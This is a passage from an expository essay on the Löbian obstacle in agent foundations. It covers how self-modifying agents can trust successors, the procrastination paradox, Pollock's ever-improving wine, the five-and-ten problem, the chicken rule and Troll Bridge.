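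This approach works only for goals that can be broken into steps. "Never let the temperature exceed 90 degrees" is such a goal, because one can check at any step whether it has held so far. A goal like "Press the button at some time" can't be broken up this way, and an agent can put it off forever. The agent also cannot prove that its successors will reason consistently after step κ, but its rule doesn't require such a proof.

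### Soundness without truth

Weaver keeps a single system too, but replaces truth with a weaker notion, assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, and Wφ means "φ is assertible". Weaver's axioms include φ → Wφ, and they let assertibility pass from premises to conclusions. They do not include Wφ → φ. Accepting that principle would mean accepting all justifications as valid at once, including any that depended on the principle itself.

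Suppose we add these axioms to PA, along with one more stating that all the main axioms are assertible. The resulting system proves that everything it proves is assertible. The proof is by induction on the lines of a derivation, since the axioms are assertible and each step of reasoning preserves assertibility.

Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that if φ would permit an act, Wφ permits it too. Suppose a machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same system, and the assistant reports a proof of φ. Under the old rule, the machine would have to check the proof itself, even though it already knew the check would succeed. The new rule lets it act on the report. It can also act if it knows that a proof exists, even if the proof is too long for anyone to write out.

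Löb's theorem made every act acceptable under the similar, failed repair that called an act acceptable if T proved it acceptable. The theorem does not apply to Wφ here, because the system would have to prove "if I prove Wφ, then Wφ". It proves only "if I prove Wφ, then WWφ", and no axiom lets it infer Wφ from WWφ. Weaver shows that if the original system is sound, the extended one never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible, however many times one applies W. Consistency would not be enough, because if the original system is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the rule would permit anything.

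Weaver finds it much harder to justify a successor that acts by itself than an assistant that only reports proofs. In his solution, each agent must prove that its act makes the goal assertible κ1 times over for the parent, κ2 times over for the successor, and so on, with the number dropping by one at each handover. Ordinary counting numbers can't decrease forever, but any finite number of the equations κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1, and so on can hold together, so adding all of them causes no contradiction. Weaver concedes that this has a "nonstandard flavor" and suspects that every solution will, unless somebody changes the problem. Two more modest options are to let the successor think but not act, or to forbid the agent to rewrite certain parts of its own code.

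### Giving up introspection

Logicians usually assume that agents know only truths, that they know whatever the logic of knowledge proves, and that if they know something, they know that they know it. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) points out that, by Löb's theorem, these assumptions imply that an agent who can think about self-referential sentences knows everything, including falsehoods. Ahrenbach therefore drops the third assumption. In one of the resulting logics, an agent believes φ only if she does not believe that she fails to know φ. If she believed that all her beliefs were knowledge, Löb's theorem would apply again.

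This isn't enough to save knowledge. Let N be the sentence "I do not know N".

1. Suppose I know N. Then N is true, so I do not know it. Hence I do not know N.
2. That is what N states, so I have proved N.
3. I know what I have proved, so I know N. This contradicts line 1.

The argument is a version of the knower paradox that David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. It does not use the assumption that if I know something, I know that I know it. Ahrenbach's logics keep the two assumptions that the argument uses, so they are consistent only for agents who cannot form N, and the standard logics are also safe for those agents.

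Dropping introspection works better for belief, because a belief need not be true and line 1 no longer follows. An agent can then be certain that she does not believe contradictions, as long as she sometimes fails to notice what she believes. This plausibly describes people, but it would be odd to build it into a machine that can read its own memory.

### Assigning probabilities to one's own probabilities

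A parent that accepts some risk could avoid the obstacle by giving probabilities to statements instead of proving them. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result of this kind by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent gives to φ. The agent's language can talk about P, and P obeys a reflection principle:

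if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

If the probability the agent assigns to a sentence lies strictly between two bounds, the agent is certain that it does. Let D be the sentence "you assign me a probability below 30%".

| Probability the agent gives D | What the agent is then certain of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | The probability is below 30%, so D is true | It must give D 100%, a contradiction |
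| 60% | The probability is above 30%, so D is false | It must give D 0%, a contradiction |
| Exactly 30% | The probability is extremely close to 30% | No contradiction |

The agent must give D a probability of exactly 30%. It can know this figure to any number of decimal places, but it cannot be certain that the figure is exactly 30%, because it would then conclude that D is false. Instead, it thinks there is a 30% chance that the figure is very slightly below 30%. A liar sentence leads to a contradiction whether it is true or false, but the agent can avoid a contradiction with D by giving it a probability right at the 30% threshold.

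Christiano and his coauthors proved that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* notes that their proof does not show how to compute one.

Löb's theorem does not hold for this agent, as Armstrong observed in *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (2013). Here □φ means "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 95%" instead of "T proves φ". The proof of Löb's theorem needs the step from □L to □□L, so an agent that gives L at least 95% would also have to give at least 95% to the claim that it does. But if the probability of L is exactly 95%, the reflection principle makes the agent certain only that it is above 94.9%, 94.99% and so on.

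No other proof could work either, because there is a counterexample. The agent gives 0 = 1 a probability of zero, and by the reflection principle it is certain that this probability is below 95%. It is therefore also certain of the conditional "if I give 0 = 1 at least 95%, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem applied to this agent, it would have to give 0 = 1 a high probability, and it doesn't. So the agent can be certain that it does not believe 0 = 1, whereas no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove that it does not prove 0 = 1.

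The reflection principle describes the agent from outside, and a limit similar to the old one returns when the agent reasons about the principle itself. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the agent must give probability zero to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and also obey a version of the principle stated in its own language. A parent of this kind could not give any positive probability to the claim that a successor just like itself met both standards.

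### Trusting one's later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, offers a more useful form of self-trust. A logical inductor is a program that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. It treats the probabilities as prices at which it will buy and sell bets. No trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited sum. The inductor therefore has to detect any pattern in its errors that such a trader could exploit.

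One consequence is that an inductor does not expect its later beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction. Suppose it thinks that after more computation it is equally likely to assign a conjecture a probability of 90% or 20%. The probability it assigns today should then be about 55%, the average of the two. If it were 80%, a trader could profit by betting against the conjecture.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a property much closer to what a parent needs. Given that it will later assign φ a probability above 95%, the inductor now assigns φ a probability of at least about 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for φ is low. This is the inference that the parent could not make in T, except that it relies on high probability instead of proof.

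Self-reference limits only the precision of this trust. An example is the sentence "on a certain later day, my probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the inductor supposes that its later probability will be exactly 50%, the sentence is false, so it should disagree with its later self. If it supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50%, it also gives the sentence a probability of about 50%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as limited-precision access to one's future beliefs. An agent deciding whether to build a successor would rarely need more precision than that.

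The main limitation is that the theorems only describe what happens in the long run. An inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and it may make any particular kind of mistake a finite number of times, with no useful bound on how many. An inductor also has beliefs but doesn't choose actions, so its trust in its later beliefs does not yet show that it would leave its own program unchanged.

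### Agents with nothing to gain from changing themselves

Demski has since lost interest in approaches to tiling based on Löb's theorem. He thinks results about probabilistic agents can be strong enough and that their solutions look less suspicious. He would also rather prove that a whole system has some safety property than demand a proof for every action.

Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility by updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Their standard example is a bet with a being that predicts people perfectly. It tosses a fair coin and asks you for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, but after heads, paying only loses $10. An agent that decides using its latest information will refuse to pay, so before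 the toss it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before the toss, so it pays and has no need to rewrite itself.

A policy gives a response to every possible observation. Some responses may be self-modifications, which force the agent to respond in certain ways later. For any policy π, let eff(π) be the policy that behaves the same way without self-modifying. It replaces each self-modification with an act that looks the same from outside, and it includes the forced responses directly. The fairness assumption is that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, so nobody rewards or punishes the agent for how it thinks.

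The theorem about an agent that chooses its entire policy in one calculation now takes three lines:

1. Let π be any policy that includes self-modification.
2. π and eff(π) behave in the same way, so by fairness they have the same expected utility.
3. eff(π) includes no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy to all the others.

Löb's theorem plays no part, because the agent never has to infer that a later decision is good from the fact that it will make that decision. That is also why the theorem left Demski and colleagues unsatisfied.

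An agent that chooses each response separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask it to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of pressing, tell it that this is now the second time, and ask again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it chooses red on the other occasion with probability p, its expected payoff in dollars is 5p for red and 10(1 − p) for green. When p is above two thirds, it chooses red, and it would gain from a modification that forced it to choose green both times.

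We can exclude such traps by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each response in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own response. With this coordination assumption and fairness, the agent again never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the coordination assumption, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable", nearly assumes the conclusion, since the agent trusts its later choices because the assumption guarantees that they fit together.

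In Demski and colleagues' best theorem, the agent knows that each of its later choices will maximise expected utility, but not which act it will choose. The theorem covers only modifications that force one response to one observation, and it still requires a weaker form of coordination. It also assumes that the agent rates its future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the best act. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

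Critics have proposed cases in which updateless agents would want to change themselves. In one, a person can either program an AI to perform some act or let the AI decide a thousand years later. The person's decision is evidence about what other people decide, while the AI's decision is evidence about what other advanced AIs decide. The person may not want the act to depend on evidence about other AIs, and so may prefer to fix the AI's choice now. Demski replies that tiling always depends on assumptions, and that the fairness assumption excludes this case because it treats an early commitment and a later decision to do the same thing as equivalent. This reply correctly defends the theorem, but it makes fairness a much stronger assumption than a ban on punishing agents for their programming language, and nobody has shown that the stronger assumption usually holds.

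Demski himself has raised another difficulty. An updateless agent that starts with a broad range of hypotheses may give some weight to an imaginary being that rewards strange behaviour. An ordinary agent can dismiss the being once the evidence counts against it, but the updateless agent may keep obeying it for the sake of possibilities it now knows to be false.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 paper, tries to remove the need for perfect estimates. It shows that if the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε, because the other steps of the proof don't magnify the error. If the agent learns from repeated decisions, the average error tends to zero. In this case, the paper assumes either that there are limits on how the agent's choices in different situations depend on one another, or that the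 agent keeps trying every combination of acts, though ever more rarely. The agent can try these combinations without irreversibly modifying itself, since fairness gives each modification the same value as a combination of ordinary acts.

Errors whose average shrinks to zero may still do unlimited damage in total. If the error in round t is 1/√t, the average over a million rounds is only about 0.002, but the total is about 2,000 and keeps growing. One bad change in an early round could also be permanent. The result is therefore most reassuring for an agent that can safely make mistakes while it learns.

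### Would ordinary confidence survive a billion changes?

How much these repairs matter in practice depends on how much confidence a self-modifying agent needs. In comments published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher wrote that practical advanced AI will almost certainly not be based on logic. The researcher used logic anyway because any general intelligence has to cope with uncertainty about what follows from what it already knows.

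Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, disputed the obstacle's importance in an online debate with Fallenstein. He argued that people predict their own behaviour fairly well without solving the problem, and that programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs. An agent can also choose a successor that is easy to check. For example, it might sort the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and verify every possible transition between groups.

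Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the obstacle, but doubted that such reasoning is reliable enough. If Steinhardt's brain ran on a computer and he tried to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping his values, Fallenstein expected that he would either ruin his values or stop early because he could not be confident enough in each change. Checking each design in detail would not be enough, because the millionth version would rest on principles that nobody understands today. He would need a general reason to trust whatever a trustworthy designer builds, and that is where the Löbian obstacle arises.

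The arithmetic supports Fallenstein if each change carries an independent risk, as in Yudkowsky's example of a million self-modifications. To have a 99% chance of keeping its values through a billion changes, an agent would need a risk of no more than one in a hundred billion per change, and no human judgment about a complicated design is nearly that reliable.

But the risks need not be independent. Suppose each version relies on T being sound and is 99.99% confident that it is. A billion such versions are either all right or all wrong about this, so the risk that T is unsound remains one in ten thousand however long the chain is. The risk that some version misapplies T does grow with the chain, but a machine can reduce it by checking each application. The agent therefore needs very reliable checking, but it does not need a proof in T that T is sound.

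Several imperfect checks might also be enough. If each of four checks misses one bad change in a thousand, together they miss one in a trillion, if their errors are independent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, examine this kind of assumption in mathematics. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we should expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2, and infinitely many in all. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs that differ by 1. That prediction is wrong because one number in each such pair is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so the only pair is 2 and 3.

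An agent that multiplies the error rates of its checks can be surprised in the same way, for instance if all four checks share a blind spot. Christiano and colleagues hope for a general procedure for weighing such arguments and revising the estimate when someone points out a connection. Such a procedure would offer something between proof and ordinary confidence, but they know of none with all the properties they want.

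People do trust successors as capable as themselves, and often rightly. Mathematicians have taught their methods to students since Euclid, over roughly ninety generations, and they still accept most of his theorems. This shows that some agents can hand their work to an equal without a proof of soundness, but it is weak evidence that an agent could do so safely a billion times. Mathematics is also not a single chain of successors, since other people can correct a teacher who goes wrong. Even if it were, ninety successes would be strong evidence only against a failure risk of more than about 3% per handover. A risk of 1% could easily have gone unnoticed, and it would almost certainly ruin an agent within a thousand handovers.

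## Goals that can be met at any later time

An agent that can't trust its successors may be unable to build any, but one that trusts them too easily can leave a task to them forever. Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox in a 2013 technical report. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains it with an agent that wants to press a button at some time and doesn't care when. Each day the agent can press or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same, and it faces the same choice the next day.

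### The argument for waiting

Let B be the sentence "an agent in this situation will press the button sooner or later." Each day, the agent checks every proof in T up to some fixed length. If one of them proves B, it waits, since it will then press later anyway. Otherwise it presses. The agent can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose I wait today. Tomorrow I will be in the same situation, and I will either press or wait.
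2. If I press tomorrow, I will have achieved my goal.
3. If I wait tomorrow, I will have found a proof of B in T.
4. Whatever T proves is true, so in that case I will press on some later day.
5. Either way I will press the button after today, so I can wait today.

Nothing in this argument depends on the date. The agent waits every day and never presses.

The mistake is in step 4, which uses □B → B inside T. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it also proves B. The agent waits exactly when T has a short proof of B, and if it waits once, it waits forever. So B is true if and only if T has no short proof of B, which makes B a Gödel sentence with a limit on proof length. If T is consistent, it therefore has no such proof, so the agent finds none and presses the button on the first day.

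Fallenstein and Soares make the same point about an agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. This agent can't approve an obviously safe successor that also uses ZFC, but for the same reason it can't justify waiting. They conclude that a solution to the Löbian obstacle must give agents more self-trust without bringing back the paradox. The goal is easy to achieve, and an agent with very little self-trust achieves it at once.

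### Which chains of trust procrastinate

Agents with consistent systems can procrastinate too, not only agents whose system contains its own soundness schema and is therefore inconsistent. In Herreshoff's list V0, V1, V2, ..., each system can use the soundness schema for the next. An agent that moves one place down the list each day can carry out step 4 every day, because it trusts tomorrow's system instead of today's. It never presses the button, and each day it falsely believes that it will press it later. The list is reliable only for goals of preventing something, and pressing the button is not such a goal.

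Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a safer list of systems, developed with Christiano. Each system proves that the next is consistent. This lets the agent trust the next system's proofs that something will never happen, but not its proofs that something eventually will, so the agent presses the button itself. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, lists a "consistency waterfall" among the designs that avoid the paradox. The construction with the parameter κ also avoids it, because the agent could justify waiting only by proving that it will press within κ more steps, and it can't rule out that κ is 0.

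Replacing proof with probability doesn't help by itself. Fallenstein and Soares report that the probabilistic agent of Christiano and his coauthors procrastinates in almost the same way. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a related example. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose that each day has its own agent, who must press the button unless the oracle assigns probability 1 to a later agent pressing it. If the oracle assigned a probability below 1 to anybody pressing from day 5 onwards, it would also have to assign a probability below 1 to anybody pressing from day 6 onwards. Agent 5 would then press, so the probability for day 5 onwards should have been 1. The only consistent answer is therefore probability 1 for every day, and this answer remains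 consistent even if nobody ever presses the button.

A commenter on the post compares this to a proof by induction that lacks a base case. Each day's answer is correct if the next day's is, but no answer is based on an actual press. Setting a last day provides the base case. If nobody can press after day 10, the oracle must answer that nobody will, and agent 10 must press if no earlier agent has. A last day also works for a single agent. If its program makes it press by day 10, T can prove this by following the program, without assuming that T is sound.

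Agents that exist at the same time can also each leave a task to another, so that none of them does it. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* considers an agent that sees a copy of itself choose an act and wants to save effort by choosing the same one. This is reasonable if the copy worked out the answer, but if every copy is imitating another, none of them has checked the act.

### Pollock's wine

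Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. The puzzle is when to drink EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. Suppose that the owner is immortal, that the wine is worth n points in year n, and that she cares only about how good it is when she drinks it. Each year, waiting one more year is better than drinking now, but if she always waits, she gets nothing.

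The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) describes the same pattern as a moral problem that doesn't involve proof or self-trust. An agent can produce n units of value at time n or leave the choice until later. Waiting always looks better, so agents who always choose the better-looking option never produce anything. This holds whether one agent lives forever or a new agent takes over each time.

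The owner's problem is in one way worse than that of the agent with the button, because the owner has no best plan. Drinking in year n is always worse than drinking in year n + 1. The agent has infinitely many best plans, since pressing the button on any day achieves the goal completely.

Even perfect knowledge of her own future choices wouldn't help her. Suppose she always makes the best choice given what she would do later. She then drinks in a given year exactly if she would never drink in any later year, and no pattern of choices fits this rule. If she would drink in year 8, she would not drink in year 9 or any year after. But then she should drink in year 9, since otherwise she would get nothing. If there is no year in which she would drink, she should drink now. A paradox of Stephen Yablo's has the same structure, with an endless list of sentences in which each states that all the later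 ones are untrue.

The agent with the button can avoid this problem. When it knows that it will press later, it is indifferent between pressing and waiting, so it can consistently press on any day. It only needs a rule for breaking ties, such as "press unless waiting is strictly better". Fallenstein and Soares's agent procrastinates because its rule lets it wait whenever it proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing. The tie-break prevents this without changing how far the agent trusts itself. But a small reward for waiting brings the problem back. If pressing on day n is worth 2 − 1/n (1, 1.5, 1.67 and so on), pressing later is always worth more than pressing now, as with the wine, so there is no tie to break.

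Löb's theorem explains why an agent can't consistently trust everything its own system proves, but not why waiting is tempting. Waiting is tempting in both puzzles because any finite delay is harmless or even useful, while an endless delay loses everything. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this kind of jump a discontinuity at infinity.

### Deadlines, discounting and rules

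The last row of this table shows the jump. The table gives the value of pressing the button or drinking the wine in different years, and the discounted columns multiply that value by 0.85 for each year of delay.

| Year of acting | Button | Wine | Button, discounted | Wine, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.44 | 2.66 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 0.38 | 2.64 |
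| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A deadline removes the last row as long as the agent acts in time. If the wine turns to vinegar after year 10, the owner should drink it in year 10 and get 10 points. But if she has to set the deadline herself, a later one is always better. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, hold that such cases have no single right choice, only better and worse ones. This is less worrying than it sounds, because any deadline is better than never drinking. In the button case, all deadlines are equally good.

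Discounting makes the value of acting shrink towards 0 as the delay grows, and never acting is also worth 0. With discounting, the agent should press the button at once, and the owner should drink the wine in year 6. She will also stick to this plan, because in year 6 the wine is worth 6 points, while waiting another year is worth only 0.85 × 7 = 5.95.

Discounting helps with the logical problem too. Once the agent knows what happens up to a given day, later days can change the total only by an amount that shrinks to zero as that day gets later. Fallenstein and Soares use this to restate "this act is at least as good as the default" as a claim that every calculation in an infinite series of finite calculations gives the required result. The safer list of systems lets an agent trust its successors about claims of this kind, so it can keep handing over its work indefinitely.

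The discount has to be large enough to outweigh the benefits of waiting. If the wine improved by 25% a year, its discounted value would still grow by about 6% a year, and the owner would wait forever. A discount also changes what the agent wants. In the discussion of reflective oracles, one participant asks whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts a certain time and then dies could ever be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Someone who answers no can't accept a discount that makes the distant future nearly worthless. A much smaller discount gives the distant future more weight but allows much longer delays. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the owner of the original wine should wait about 10,000 years.

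A risk of losing the opportunity has the same effect without changing the agent's values. If the owner has a 1% chance each year of dying or dropping the bottle, the factor is 0.99, and she should drink after about a century. Any real agent might break down before tomorrow, so it has a reason to press the button today.

The remaining repair is a rule that requires action by a certain step. If the owner only decides that 10 points would satisfy her, she may again end up with nothing. According to the *Infinity in ethics* entry, if stopping at 10 is acceptable, then so is waiting, because more value is still available, and the same is true of each further delay. The entry's solution is to judge whole strategies. "Drink in year 10" is acceptable because it yields 10 points, while "never drink" is unacceptable because it yields nothing.

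She may still be tempted to break her rule when year 10 arrives. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss this with an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve can safely eat any finite number of pieces, but if she eats infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. One more piece never makes the difference, so she takes them all. Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, since piece 1,000,001 is just as tempting. Arntzenius and colleagues think that if Eve is sure that each choice doesn't influence her later ones, she is rational at every step and needs the power to bind herself. They contrast her with Fred, who must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely many times. No single answer matters, so he has no temptation to resist, and intending to say "1" every time may be enough.

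The button is like Fred's game in this respect, because an agent that plans to press it by day 10 never has a reason to break the plan. With the wine, the agent has to bind itself to a plan, which may be easier for a machine than for a person. A machine that can rewrite its own program can install a short, unchangeable routine that opens the bottle in year 10.

### How people finish what could always wait

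The economist George Akerlof once fell into something very like the procrastination paradox. While living in India, he meant to send his colleague Joseph Stiglitz a box of clothes. According to The New Yorker, he decided every morning for more than eight months to send it the next morning. Like the agent with the button, he relied on a later self who reasoned just as he did. He finally sent the clothes shortly before he left the country, when another friend was shipping some things to the United States.

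Posting the box was a nuisance, unlike pressing the button. Akerlof's *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991) models such behaviour as a series of small errors that can add up to a large loss. Similarly, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Rational procrastination*, imagines a professor who values present pleasure more than future pleasure and keeps putting off an important phone call to play a computer game. Suppose he loses 10 units of pleasure if he calls today, each day's delay adds 2 to the loss, and he gives all future losses half their weight. Calling today counts as a loss of 10 and calling tomorrow as a loss of only 6, so he waits. The next day the losses are 12 and 7, so he waits again. This kind of discounting causes delay because it gives special weight to whichever day is the present.

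People also put off pleasures. UCLA Anderson Review's *When Delayed Gratification Backfires* reports on a graduate-school wine club whose members opened about two ordinary bottles a week but kept special ones, which cost $93 on average, for about two years. Suzanne Shu and Marissa Sharif, who studied the club, attribute such delays partly to fear of regret and partly to overestimating the chance of a perfect occasion. In 2000, the wine columnists Dorothy Gaiter and John Brecher responded to the same habit by founding Open That Bottle Night, held on the last Saturday in February. The date has no connection to any particular bottle, but it gives the owner a reason to stop waiting for a better occasion.

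Deadlines seem to help with small tasks. Shu and Ayelet Gneezy gave 64 students a $6 gift certificate for a café. Nearly a third of those who had three weeks to use it did so, compared with 6% of those who had two months. If the groups were equal in size, that is only about ten people compared with two. But *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower* (Burger, Charness and Lynham, 2010) found that regular deadlines did not reduce procrastination on a lengthy task.

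Large projects often end because waiting longer becomes risky. Charles Darwin sketched his theory of natural selection in 1842 and could have kept improving the case for it indefinitely. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing much the same theory, and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* the following year. Darwin's example shows that an agent can achieve an open-ended goal without first proving that it will. It doesn't show when an immortal owner should drink a wine that keeps improving, because Darwin risked dying or losing priority if he waited.

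## Choosing an action when the choice can be proved in advance

An agent that procrastinates relies on a prediction about its later choices. An agent that knows its own program may also be able to prove what it is about to do now, and this can make it get even a very easy decision wrong. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that wants only money chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. It should take the $10, but if it chooses by looking for proofs about itself, it may take the $5.

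### A valid proof for the worse choice

The agent knows its own program and knows that it will receive whichever note it takes. It searches all the proofs in T up to some generous length for statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Let φ be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". Its truth depends on what the agent does:

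| Statement | If the agent takes $5 | If the agent takes $10 |
|---|---|---|
| If I take $5, I get $5 | True | True, because the "if" part is false |
| If I take $10, I get $0 | True, because the "if" part is false | False |
| φ (both together) | True | False |

The agent can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose T proves φ. Then I will find a proof that favours the $5, and I will take the $5.
2. I will get $5, so the first half of φ is true. I will not take the $10, so the second half is true too.
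3. Therefore, if T proves φ, then φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ.

The agent finds this proof and takes the $5. Every step of the proof is valid, and φ is true. But the second half of φ is true only because the agent rejects the $10, and it does so only because it has proved φ. Thinking longer doesn't help, because φ contains no error to find.

Step 1 assumes the proof is short enough for the agent to find. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited time and memory, so limiting the agent's search does not by itself prevent the mistake.

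The online post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent like this is hard-coded to look for one particular kind of proof, which makes its failure less interesting. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" here. An agent that took whichever note was better according to the first proof it found could find the short, straightforward proof that $10 is more, and take the $10.

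But an honest proof isn't always shorter. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev supposes that a long calculation takes place before the $10 is paid out. An honest proof has to include the steps of this calculation. The misleading proof can leave them out, because it doesn't involve what happens after the agent takes the $10. An agent that tries short proofs first may then take the $5. Slepnev also describes an agent that receives proofs from a separate program and only checks them. A malicious program could steer this agent towards the $5 using only valid proofs.

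### Doing whatever one has proved one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that stops such proofs. Before the agent compares payoffs, it looks for a proof that it will not take some act, and if it finds one, it takes that act immediately. Slepnev and Nesov called this playing chicken with the universe, and Slepnev published the argument for it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). For an agent with a limited search, it goes like this:

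1. Suppose the agent finds a proof that it will not take the $10. By the rule, it takes the $10.
2. T can check this finite calculation, so T also proves that the agent takes the $10. T is then inconsistent.
3. So if T is consistent, the agent never finds a proof that it will not take the $10.
4. A misleading proof would show that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0. T also has a proof that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10. Together these would prove that the agent will not take the $10, which step 3 excludes.

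The search for proofs about its own acts has to go slightly further than the search for payoffs, so that it covers the combined proof in step 4. The agent then finds only honest proofs and takes the $10. If T is consistent, the agent never has to carry out the rule's threat. (Slepnev's original agent uses an idealised device that finds proofs of any length. In that case, T has to be sound and not merely consistent.)

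An agent can also follow the rule without having it written into its program. Suppose it starts with the best payoff, trying to prove that taking the $5 yields $10 and then that taking the $10 yields $10. If T proved that the agent will not take the $5, it would also prove "if I take the $5, I get $10", because the "if" part would be false. The agent would then take the $5 and refute the proof. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that choose by such proofs and know the order in which they look for them. For these agents, starting with the best possible payoff for every act is the only search order that guarantees the best choice whatever the true payoffs.

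As Benson-Tilsen notes, the rule makes the agent deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its program would keep the rule. The best-first method also works only when an agent assesses its own program. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein apply it to a program that always chooses "low", when the payoffs for "high", "medium" and "low" are 3, 2 and 1. The method may recommend "medium", because the program provably never chooses it, which makes the statement "if it chooses medium, it gets 3" true.

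### Troll Bridge

Demski's Troll Bridge problem, which uses results by Sam Eisenstat, shows that agents with this protection can still fall for a different argument from Löb's theorem. An agent can cross a bridge for 10 points or stay where it is for 0. If the agent crosses and T is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. T is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing yields 10. Let ψ be the statement "if I cross, I get −10".

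1. Suppose T proves ψ, and suppose that I cross.
2. I cross only if T proves that crossing yields 10. Together with ψ, this means that T proves I will not cross.
3. T can also follow the steps of my program, so it proves that I do cross. T is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if T proves ψ, then ψ is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves ψ.

The agent doesn't cross. This is unsurprising, since the bridge is safe only if T is consistent, which the agent can't prove. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode is strange, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

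An agent that weighs probabilities should accept a small risk of an explosion for 10 points. Suppose it is certain of everything T proves and maximises its expected score, except that it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. This exception is modelled on the chicken rule, and the troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of it. If T proved ψ, the agent would expect −10 from crossing and would prefer to stay. Only the exception could then make it cross, so ψ would be true. By Löb's theorem, T proves ψ, and the agent stays. It would stay even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, because it treats the explosion as certain rather than as a small risk.

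The agent refuses to cross the bridge because of what crossing would reveal about its reasoning. Somebody who knew its program and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion, but that is a weak defense of the agent, which is still deciding whether to cross. A chess player would make a similar mistake if she saw that giving up her queen forces checkmate in four moves, but refused because only weak players give up their queens and a weak player would bungle the next three moves. Her reasoning is circular, because she uses the conclusion that the move is bad as evidence that it is bad.

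The version of Troll Bridge with probabilities is unfair because the troll punishes a way of thinking, which breaks the fairness assumption behind the theorems on updateless agents. The first version doesn't have this problem, because everyone who crosses gets 10 points, whatever their reasons.

### Uncertainty and experiments

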